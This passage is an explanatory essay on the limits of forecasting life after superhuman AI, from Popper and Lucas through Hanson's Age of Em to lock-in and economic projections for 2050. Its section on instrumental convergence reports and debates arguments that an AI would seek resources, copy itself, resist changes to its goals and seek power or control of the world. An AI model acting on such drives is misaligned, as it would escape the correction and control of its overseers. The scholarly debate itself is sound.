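Popper thought the second step convincing in itself, since people cannot "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who had described in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have invented much of it. Popper admitted that this was not a full proof, and offered one in a later book. There he tried to show that no predictor, whether a scientist or "a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If Popper was right, a superhuman AI could not predict its own discoveries this way either.

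The second step holds for the content of a discovery, but people can still predict that someone will make it. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that AI would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The experts didn't need to know a proof to expect this. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

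The move from the second step to the third is a bigger problem. Knowledge can influence history strongly without influencing every part of it enough to spoil a forecast. The argument does not depend on AI, so if it ruled out all forecasts of history, it already did so in 1957. In 1958 the United Nations projected the world's population in 2000 to within 4%. Between those two dates, doctors began to prescribe the contraceptive pill and farmers began to grow much more productive varieties of wheat and rice. Both changes rested on new knowledge and affected how many people were born or survived. The demographers may have been lucky, but the world's population was clearly not beyond prediction.

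Popper wrote in the same preface that his argument ruled out predictions only so far as the growth of knowledge might affect the events in question. He did not mean that nobody can predict anything about history, and read that way, the argument proves too much. He thought economists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. Forecasts of life after superhuman AI are conditional in the same way, so his argument leaves room for them.

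AI would make the limit Popper described much more severe. If AI did a century's worth of research in ten years, a ten-year forecast would be subject to as many unforeseen discoveries as a hundred-year forecast at the old pace. Forecasts would go out of date sooner, especially in medicine, weapons and other fields that depend heavily on discoveries. But the change would come gradually as research sped up, and Popper's argument gives no reason to expect a date beyond which nothing can be predicted.

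Popper's second argument bears more on the dates in singularity forecasts than on what follows the singularity. He argued that there are no laws of historical development, only trends, and that a trend, unlike a law of nature, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. On this view, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend, and nobody can rely on it without knowing which conditions sustain it.

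### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a more precise account of how forecasts fail when the world changes. He argued that the large statistical models economists then used to advise governments could not predict the effects of a new policy.

1. The relationships between economic quantities depend on people's decisions.
2. People's decisions depend on the rules they live under and expect to continue.
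3. When the rules change, people decide differently.
4. Therefore relationships measured under the old rules may fail under the new ones.

The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and it seemed that governments could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But once people expected the inflation, they built it into wages and contracts, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

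The critique also applies to AI. Suppose that in a hypothetical economy, every 1% rise in output has gone with a 0.5% rise in employment. A forecaster who knew that output would double would predict about 41% more jobs, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. But the relationship held only because companies needed more people to produce more. If AI can do the extra work, output could double while employment fell, and the forecaster could not have learned this from any amount of data from before the change.

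Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that a new policy does not change, such as what people want and what technology makes possible. Forecasters of life after superhuman AI have fewer such things to rely on, because technology would change too, and AI systems might make many of the decisions that people make now. Forecasters can still ask why a relationship held and whether AI would remove that reason. In the invented economy, someone who asked why more output meant more jobs would have known not to trust the figure of 41%.

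The critique therefore gives forecasters a reason to distrust extrapolated trends and a way to identify which ones to distrust first. It does not support Vinge's conclusion, because a forecaster who knows that an old relationship will fail knows something about the new world.

### The replies of 1998

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Several argued against the claim that nobody could know what would come after it.

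The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He treated it as a separate claim from very fast progress and from superintelligence, either of which could be true without it. It is also a very strong claim, since it means that people cannot learn about the later world, not just that they lack this knowledge now. Bostrom pointed out that if it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell how present actions would affect the result.

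This does not prove the claim false, since steering might really be pointless, but few people who make the claim accept that consequence. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make some outcomes less harmful than others, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Anyone who thinks one starting point is better than another has already made a prediction. Brand described another harm of treating the future as unknowable. He wrote that when people believe they cannot see decades ahead, they begin to value speed for its own sake and to see behaviour they would once have called reckless as decisive.

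Bostrom also distinguished predicting a superhuman mind from understanding it, which the goldfish analogy conflates. Ordinary people might never grasp what it is like to be such a mind, and in this sense it could be as far beyond them as they are beyond goldfish, but they might still usefully predict much of what it does. Yampolskiy quotes some of Bostrom's own predictions, such as how a superintelligence would spread through space.

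The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure of the result, but the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. Nielsen counted a future as unpredictable only if people had to give every possibility the same probability. He thought it ridiculous to say this of the world after superhuman AI, since the laws of physics would at least rule out some possibilities, such as faster-than-light signals. Nielsen knew that this standard of predictability was easy to meet. He was not sure that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop, since forecasters do badly at this even in existing societies.

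### Whether lesser minds can understand greater ones

In his own contribution, Hanson disputed Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that no creature can understand another one far enough above it. Hanson thought that people differ from goldfish in kind, because people have a general ability to form abstract ideas and express them in language, and goldfish seem to have none. A mind with this ability can follow almost anything that someone explains in enough detail. Even some very stupid computer programs can do this. Groups of people also understand and manage things that are too complicated for any one member.

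Another contributor compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between an old computer and a new one. The new computer has more memory and runs faster, but both can do the same kinds of calculation. The contributor saw no evidence of anything as far above people as a computer is above a wristwatch, which would be a difference in kind.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would be "permanently clueless" in a world with superhuman AI, but weaker reasons to think that people can predict that world now. Nobody can explain it to them before the AI exists. A prediction must also come in time to be useful. An old computer can in principle do any calculation that a new one can, but its forecast of next week's weather is useless if it takes a thousand years. Similarly, people might understand what a superhuman AI had done and still be unable to work it out beforehand.

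Hanson expected the future to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has. He asked Vinge to disown the phrase "completely unknowable" because it stopped intelligent people from thinking any further. His later book, *The Age of Em*, describes one possible society of copied human minds.

### A horizon that depends on the observer

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor in 1998, suggested replacing "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". A horizon's position depends on the observer, and people with different knowledge have different horizons, which move as they do. Chislenko thought most people had never understood how technology and society were changing, so for them the future had already become unintelligible. Large research organisations with better models might keep up for much longer.

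In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled hearing a similar objection from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the change would be smooth and intelligible to people who took part in it, and he said, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge said he was still more committed to the event horizon than most people, but conceded that it might not matter if the transition took years and people became more intelligent along the way.

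If Chislenko was right, calling the future "unpredictable" is incomplete without saying who is predicting it and when. An economist in 2040 may be able to say a good deal about 2050, even if superhuman AI arrives in 2045. But someone choosing a pension or designing a law in 2026 needs to know what can be predicted in 2026. Moravec's confidence that he would follow events as they happened did not let him describe them in 1982.

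### Kurzweil's black hole

Kurzweil accepts that the singularity has an event horizon but argues that people today can still reason about the world beyond it. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he asks how people whose brains perform at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second could imagine what a civilisation capable of 10⁶⁰ will think and do in 2099. He answers that physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes even though nobody has been inside one. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he called seeing past the horizon "difficult rather than impossible".

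Kurzweil's reply depends on which part of the black hole is meant. The singularity itself lies at the centre, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Brand quotes, wrote that the laws of science would break down there. Kurzweil is talking about the event horizon, which lies further out. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the same laws hold just inside the horizon as just outside it, so physicists can calculate what happens there even though they cannot observe it. Kurzweil's reply therefore works for any part of the future in which known laws still hold. The laws of physics presumably will, but the comparison with black holes cannot settle the point in dispute, which is whether anything people have learned about wages, elections or families will also hold.

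Kurzweil also mentions Hawking radiation, a faint glow that black holes should give off, which may carry coded information about what is inside. No comparable information reaches forecasters from the future, so they have to rely on theory alone, and theories of society are much less reliable than theories of gravity.

### Particular inventions and general outcomes

Suppose that a superhuman AI exists in 2040 and the people who control it want to eradicate malaria. The arguments against prediction apply to some questions about what happens next far more than to others.

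| Question | Main obstacle | What a forecaster can still say in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which drug, vaccine or change to mosquitoes will the AI use? | Popper's argument and the chess argument | Very little beyond a list of known approaches |
| Will malaria disappear? | Doubt about the AI's goal, its abilities and its opponents | Probably, if the AI pursues the goal and nobody equally capable resists |
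| How many nurses will hospitals employ afterwards? | The Lucas critique | Present ratios of nurses to patients are a poor guide |
| Will the people in control want to eradicate malaria at all? | Ordinary uncertainty about human choices | About as much as for other political decisions |

The second answer depends on conditions that the forecaster can't be sure will hold. If there is an 80% chance that the AI pursues the goal without serious opposition, and a 90% chance that it succeeds if it does, the probability of eradication by this route is 72%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. But someone who knew nothing about such a world would have to think malaria was as likely to become ten times as common as to be eradicated, and none of the arguments gives a reason to think the two are equally likely.

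## What might still be predictable after superhuman AI

People have based predictions about a world with superhuman AI on four things: the laws of physics, the means that help with almost any goal, economic competition, and the values of whoever holds power when the change comes. Predictions based on physics are the most reliable, but people can learn little from them about how anyone would live. Predictions based on economics are far more detailed and far more likely to be wrong. The arguments about values imply that people today might be able to predict more about the distant future than about the first decades after superhuman AI arrives.

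### Limits set by physics

Nothing travels faster than light. If a superhuman AI appeared in 2045 and launched probes at once, none could reach the nearest star beyond the Sun before 2049, and by 2100 the AI could not have affected anything more than 55 light years away.

The speed of light also limits growth. A civilisation can reach at most a sphere whose radius grows at that speed, so the sphere's volume grows with the cube of time. Between the 100th and 200th years of expansion, the volume increases eightfold, or about 2.1% a year. Between the 1,000th and 1,100th years, it increases by a third, or about 0.3% a year. The use of matter and energy therefore can't keep growing exponentially, whatever the AI's goals, although people or machines might go on getting more value from each kilogram.

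Computation has an energy cost as well. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which sounds negligible. But Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 has one year's new computers performing 10³⁵ calculations per second. If each calculation erased a single bit at room temperature, those machines would need 2.9 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 15 times as much power as humanity uses today. One $1,000 computer would draw nearly 290 kilowatts. Kurzweil knew about the limit and pointed to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Very cold machines would also release less heat per bit, though cooling them takes energy. Landauer's limit therefore leaves Kurzweil's forecast possible, but only if computers change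 fundamentally or the energy supply grows enormously.

Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. A system with average energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) fully distinguishable states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting the whole kilogram to energy gives E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A computer running at that speed would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, so Lloyd was describing an upper limit rather than a practical design. The limit is too high to narrow forecasts much.

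These predictions assume that the known laws are correct in the conditions that matter. An AI might discover physics that loosens one of the limits. It might also find new limits. In 1982, for example, physicists used only equations known since the 1920s to show that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Even a forecaster who knew every limit would need to know something about the AI's goals to predict whether it will launch any probes.

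### Means that help with almost any goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. If its designers manage to give it a stable goal, it will pursue that goal. If they create it by copying a human brain, it may keep some of that person's motives. If nobody knows its goal, a forecaster can still ask what would be useful for almost any goal. The third way matters because Bostrom thought that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any goal, so an extremely intelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach.

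Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". In Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gives the example of an AI that wants only to play good chess. More resources would help it play better, so it should try to get them. For similar reasons it should improve its algorithms, copy itself and resist any change to its goal. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals is much the same: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares these goals to fuel, which nearly all drivers need at some point, wherever they are going.

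Bostrom used this argument to make his most specific prediction, that a superintelligence without serious rivals would send out self-copying probes to settle space in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light. Even an AI whose only goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might do this. After making them, it could have reason to keep using extra resources to check that there really were 32, as long as checking didn't set back any of its goals. The prediction would fail if rivals had already claimed the resources. Bostrom also warned that an AI might pursue these goals by methods that nobody had thought of.

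Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will try to get it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because it would take too much of their time and they would probably fail. An AI also has to weigh drawbacks, risks and alternatives. Someone who says these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence is already assuming something about what it wants, since a drawback is something an agent would prefer to avoid.

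Gallow examines what follows from rationality alone by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires. Each possible outcome gets a random score for how well it would satisfy her. The scores are independent, and all outcomes have the same expected score. If Sia has to choose between two acts, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her much more powerful.

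When Sia has more than two acts to choose from, or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. She tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over many outcomes, so it is rarely the best available, whereas a sure outcome can be excellent or terrible. In many simple cases she also tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom expected. Finally, she tends to prefer acts that offer more choices later. Suppose ten prizes appear, one per day, and she can take only one. The first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she waits.

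A bias towards later choices is different from a desire to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to prefer it if her desires are random. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking, and concluded that Bostrom's thesis is "mostly false".

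This result depends heavily on what "random" means. Real goals have more structure than Sia's. An AI that likes paperclips in one possible world will probably like them in most others, and a factory would be useful in many of those worlds. Companies also train AI for particular tasks, which makes some goals much more likely than others. Gallow sets the effect of training aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. So the paper shows that we can predict little from an AI's rationality alone, but someone who knew how a company had trained the AI might predict more.

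In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that they will. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that an agent can bring about. An agent that gains options and loses none can always do at least as well as before, whatever its goal. But most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and then nobody can say which choice gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goal.

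Tarsney proves this with a choice between two acts. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the first act lets an AI rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An AI that dislikes just one outcome should choose the first act, which lets it avoid that outcome for certain. An AI that likes just one should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%.

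The difficulty nearly disappears when an agent could gain almost total control, because it could then bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be most predictive for an AI with a good chance of taking control of the world, and much less predictive for one AI among many powerful rivals. The theory does not need to be precise to serve as a warning, since Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be ample reason for worry. But it provides little description of the world after superhuman AI, because an AI that has secured its power could use it for almost anything.

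### The Age of Em

If many powerful agents compete, economics may allow predictions that the theory of a single agent cannot. Bostrom made this point in his 1998 comments on Vinge, though he suspected there might not be several independent agents. Hanson assumed there would be, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he worked out one possible society in great detail.

The "ems" of the title are brain emulations. To make one, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell handles signals, and run the whole model on a computer, where it would think and talk like the original person. Hanson assumes this becomes cheap before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He then applies standard economics and social science to a world where companies can copy workers like software.

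Hanson's first major conclusion is that wages collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled job pays $50,000 a year and the computer needed to run an em costs $2,000 a year. A company that runs one more copy of a suitable em gains $48,000 a year. Its competitors do the same, and each extra worker pushes the wage down slightly. Copying remains profitable until the wage falls to about $2,000. Human workers have avoided this because people take about twenty years to raise and richer parents have not had more children. Neither limit applies to ems. Humans could not live on such wages, so in his account they live on income from property, and those who own nothing need help from others.

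Hanson expects ems who work together to crowd into a few dense cities, because the speed of light limits how quickly they can communicate. He expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human. A signal sent 10,000 kilometres and back takes at least 0.067 seconds, which would feel to such an em like more than a minute. Across a city 30 kilometres wide, the round trip takes 0.0002 seconds and would feel like a fifth of a second. The cities would be full of computer hardware and the pipes that cool it, and humans would live elsewhere.

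Hanson bases other conclusions on competition. Since anyone can be copied without limit, employers copy the best worker for each kind of job, and most ems descend from fewer than a thousand humans. The economy doubles every month or so. Hanson thinks the era might last only one or two calendar years, which an em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as one or two thousand years.

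Many critics reject the premise that brain emulations will come before other human-level AI. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human ability in twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, and at that pace reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. He therefore thought brain emulation would probably come first. Since then, companies have built very capable AI without scanning anyone's brain, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so the order Hanson expected now looks wrong.

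His argument about wages applies to AI better than the rest of the book does. It requires workers that companies can copy cheaply, and AI agents would meet that condition as well as ems. His inferences from human nature, such as how ems would make friends, fall in love and spend their leisure, do not apply to AI with a different kind of mind.

Others accepted the premise for the sake of argument but disputed Hanson's conclusions. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, expected owners to copy the most docile workers and treat them as slaves. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in 2016, thought that people who could run a brain as software would soon learn to alter it, so ems would not stay recognisably human for long. Governments could also limit the number of copies by law, in which case wages might never fall to the cost of the hardware. Hanson's method cannot show whether governments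 would pass or enforce such a law.

Even a careful chain of inferences becomes less likely to hold with each added step. The table shows the chance that the whole chain holds. The percentage at the top is the chance that each step holds if all the earlier ones do.

| Number of steps | 90% each | 95% each | 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
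| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If a forecast depends on ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%. If 90% is instead the chance of each step considered on its own, the result depends on how often the steps fail together. The chance that all ten hold is 90% if they always hold or fail together, and zero if no two ever fail together.

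*The Age of Em* contains far more than ten inferences, but few of its conclusions depend on all of them. The predicted fall in wages depends on perhaps four: copyable workers exist, they are cheap to run, the law allows unlimited copies, and employers compete. At 90% each, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. Hanson's wage forecast is therefore more credible than his account of everyday life in an em city. The details in that account make the society easier to picture, but each one lowers the probability that the whole account is right.

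### The track hypothesis

In 1998, Bostrom offered another basis for prediction, which he called the track hypothesis. He reasoned that people should be able to influence the first superintelligence's values, because they will either build it or turn into it. With advanced enough technology, it could then rearrange the world to suit those values. For every set of values, some state of the world satisfies it as fully as possible, and Bostrom suggested that history would settle onto a track leading to one of these states. A forecaster who accepts this hypothesis needs only to list the values that the most influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence appears.

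Even a forecaster who knew which values would prevail might be unable to describe the result. If the AI's goal were to maximize pleasure in the universe, nobody today could say what arrangement of matter would achieve that, or what such extreme pleasure would feel like.

The hypothesis also requires the builders to give the AI the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. An AI with values nobody chose would still follow a track, but knowing influential people's values would not help predict which one.

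The AI must then keep its values. Bostrom argues that agents have reason to do so, because they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have them later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires this. It argues that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so never fails in this way. Bostrom's defenders can reply that the agent decides to abandon the goal while it still has it, and can see that doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Even if they are wrong, an AI could keep its goals because someone designed it to protect them.

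### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would let people store a detailed description of almost any values without losing information, and build institutions that faithfully act on them. They thought such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

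The philosopher William MacAskill explains how this might work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose a dominant government wants its constitution to last for ever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes all military and police robots obey it. It stores copies in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, it regularly loads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpret the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

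Empires, religions and ruling families have rarely kept control for long, which seems to be evidence against MacAskill's view. He replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet always ends up in one slot. He thinks the main causes of past upheavals could disappear. Rulers would no longer have to die if they were digital minds. Children often reject their parents' values, but people could design AI and perhaps their own descendants to share them. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would rarely face the kind of new technology that has upset old powers. Foreign conquest would end if one state ruled the world, or if distant star systems proved much easier to defend than to attack.

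A government would not need all these tools at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", world leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. This is another chain of steps, and it lasts only if each period is safer than the one before. If every period carries a 10% risk of losing power, the chance of keeping power through ten periods, which span more than 10,000 years, is 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance of never losing power is about 81%.

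A regime with a constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically none of lasting a million. To have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of collapse would have to be one in a million. No human institution has shown that it can achieve this. The case for lock-in therefore depends on AI being far more reliable than any past government, and there is no direct evidence yet that it would be.

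Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century relies partly on lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed lock-in among his weakest points, called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

### Why the distant future might be easier to predict

If lock-in is possible, forecasts need not keep getting less accurate the further ahead they look. The years around the arrival of superhuman AI could be the hardest to predict. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The first atomic bomb test then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think at their normal speed, so leaders have much less time for each decision. Small accidents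 could then decide who wins, and forecasters would have little chance of predicting them.

After a lock-in, fewer things could change. A person in 2026 might have no idea who will govern any large country in 2050, but might still reasonably say that if one institution with fixed values controls the world in the year 3000, it will probably still control it in 3100.

But knowing that a lock-in will happen does not tell a forecaster which outcome will be locked in. Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty, with far fewer outcomes possible afterwards than before. Most knowledge of the outcome therefore becomes available only when the lock-in happens. If ten sets of values each have an equal chance of winning, a forecaster today has a 10% chance of naming the right one, however long it then lasts. People can now predict only the features that most of the possible winners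 share, such as an effort to protect their own power. Bostrom's track hypothesis narrows the list further only if someone can tell in advance who will be influential and whether they will get the AI they want.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread between good and bad, to fall by about a third this century. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 18%. On his estimate, most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would still remain in 2100.

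## Projections for 2050 with and without transformative AI

Official projections for 2050 mostly extend past trends, and those that include AI show it adding very little to growth. In economic models where AI does most of the work, output could grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Economists and other forecasters expect growth much closer to the official figures, even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030. A planner who takes all these possibilities seriously needs a far wider range than the official one, or plans that would work reasonably well in several futures.

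### Population in 2050

In 2024, the United Nations projected a world population of about 9.7 billion in 2050. It expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to about 10.2 billion, 700 million fewer than it had expected a decade earlier, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). UN demographers project each country's birth and death rates from past trends and make no separate assumption about AI.

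Population projections for late in the century can change a lot even without AI. The UN now sees an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from 30% a decade ago, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. The projected total for 2050 is less likely to change as much, because most people who will be alive then have already been born.

Even an extreme change in births or deaths would have a limited effect on the population by 2050. If AI ended all deaths in 2040, the population in 2050 would be about 800 million, or 8%, higher than projected, because about 80 million people a year would otherwise die in the 2040s. If births halved in 2040 instead, it would be about 7% lower. Only a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity would make the projection badly wrong, and the UN does not allow for one. But planners mostly use population figures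 to estimate the number of workers, taxpayers and pensioners, and AI could change how many people work even if the population projection is right.

### Output and government debt

*OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025), the latest update of the OECD's scenarios, projects that growth in world output will slow from about 2.9% a year now to 2.1% in the early 2040s, mainly because the working-age population will grow more slowly. It also projects that growth in output per person will fall from about 2% to 1¼% a year by 2050.

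The rate of technical progress is the assumption that AI would be most likely to upset. Guillemette sets it at 1% a year, based on the average for the large advanced economies over the past 30 years or so. All six scenarios in the update use this rate. They differ in how fast countries switch to clean energy, what the switch costs and how much damage climate change does.

Before 2019 the OECD used 1.5%. An extra half a percentage point a year would make output about 13% larger after 25 years. The gap between Guillemette's two climate assumptions, under which warming reduces 2050 output by 4% or 17%, is about the same size. A modest AI effect could therefore matter as much by 2050 as the uncertainty about climate damage. Guillemette warns readers not to treat any of the scenarios as predictions.

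The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does include AI in its projections. It expects AI to make American output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). This assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. CBO's budget projections run for thirty years, but it has not published its AI assumptions beyond the first ten (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law and calls its economic projections "highly uncertain". Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI, but added, "I don't think anybody can know."

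Government debt would be hard to predict even if we knew how much AI would add to growth. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, output would be 16% higher by then and debt would be 39 percentage points lower, at about 136% of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. In past decades, politicians have kept much of this spending roughly steady as a share of GDP. If they do so again, much of the improvement will disappear.

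### When AI can do the work

In the OECD's model, output depends on capital (such as machines and buildings), the number of workers and how efficient they are:

output = capital^0.33 × (efficiency × workers)^0.67

Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26), because the same workers have to use twice as many machines. Doubling the number of workers as well would double output, but investors cannot increase the number of people. If AI systems could do everything workers do, companies could buy labour as they now buy machines. Output could then grow as fast as the economy could build AI systems and the equipment they need.

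The growth rate depends on what the equipment costs. In a hypothetical example, an AI system, with its robots and power supply, costs as much as the output it produces in a year. Its owners reinvest half of that output, and a fifth of the equipment wears out each year. The equipment and its output then grow by 50% − 20% = 30% a year, which Davidson used as the threshold for explosive growth in his 2021 paper. If the equipment costs two years' output instead of one, growth is only 5%. The OECD assumes that capital will be worth 3.4 years' output in the long run. Explosive growth would therefore require machines that can replace workers and that cost much less, relative to their output, than today's capital.

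Growth could speed up further if AI also did research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Trammell and Korinek's review of models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, the old feedback between output and new ideas resumes, and growth can become hyperbolic. The paper also cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour, though they think regulation or physical limits might prevent it.

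Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment in computing produces more capable AI, the AI takes over more tasks and raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing. The model includes adjustment costs, which make very fast expansion more expensive. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, and each set produces a different growth path, so GATE gives no single forecast for 2050. People can check some of the steps, such as spending on computing, against new figures every year.

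### What could slow growth down

Most work consists of many tasks, and a few slow ones, which the economist Charles Jones calls weak links, can hold up the rest. Suppose a company takes ten days to make a product. If AI reduces five of those days to almost nothing, the company can work about twice as fast, however much better the AI gets at its half of the work. If AI takes over nine of the ten days, the company can work ten times as fast, and if it takes over 99% of the time, a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up production far more than automating the first few.

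In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti modelled an economy with weak links in both production and research, using evidence from American economic history. Growth in the model accelerates slowly for decades, leaving output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Dynan and colleagues also cite Jones's finding that the major new technologies of the past 150 years barely changed growth in output per person. AI might likewise replace older sources of growth as they fade instead of adding to them. This history is weaker evidence about AI that could take over the weak links, since earlier technologies always left many tasks to people.

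Scarce inputs could also limit growth. AI needs electricity, land and minerals, and companies cannot increase their supply as quickly as they can copy software. If an input in fixed supply had a weight of 0.1 in a formula like the OECD's, doubling every other input would raise output by 87% instead of 100%. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects AI to use 4% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1% in 2024, and 15% in 2050 if AI advances rapidly.

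People may also not want ever more of what AI produces. An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by spending on each. If AI-made goods account for 10% of spending and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%, the economy grows by 4.8%. If those goods then become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 5%, growth falls to 3.4%, even though AI is as productive as before. The economists in the survey expect work to shift in this way. If AI advances rapidly, they expect care and service workers to make up 57% of the American labour force in 2050, up from 46% in 2025.

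Economists' estimates of AI's effect differ enormously, largely because they make different assumptions about how much human work AI can replace. The table includes several estimates that Karger and colleagues cite. The last column compares an economy after 25 years at each rate with one without the AI effect. For the two highest rates, the comparison economy grows by 2% a year.

| Estimate | Annual rate | Output after 25 years |
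|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, near-term AI | 0.07 points extra | 2% higher |
| CBO | 0.1 points extra | 3% higher |
| OECD study of countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 points extra | 10% to 38% higher |
| Korinek, after AGI | 18% growth | 38 times as high |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% growth | 430 times as high |

The comparison is rough because some of these rates are for productivity and others for output. The three lowest estimates also cover only about the next ten years, and none of them shows what would happen if AI could do nearly all work.

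### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. He argued that growth could accelerate without limit only if computing could easily replace other goods and inputs, including labour. In that case, the statistics should show people spending a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, owners of capital receiving a growing share of income, and productivity growth accelerating.

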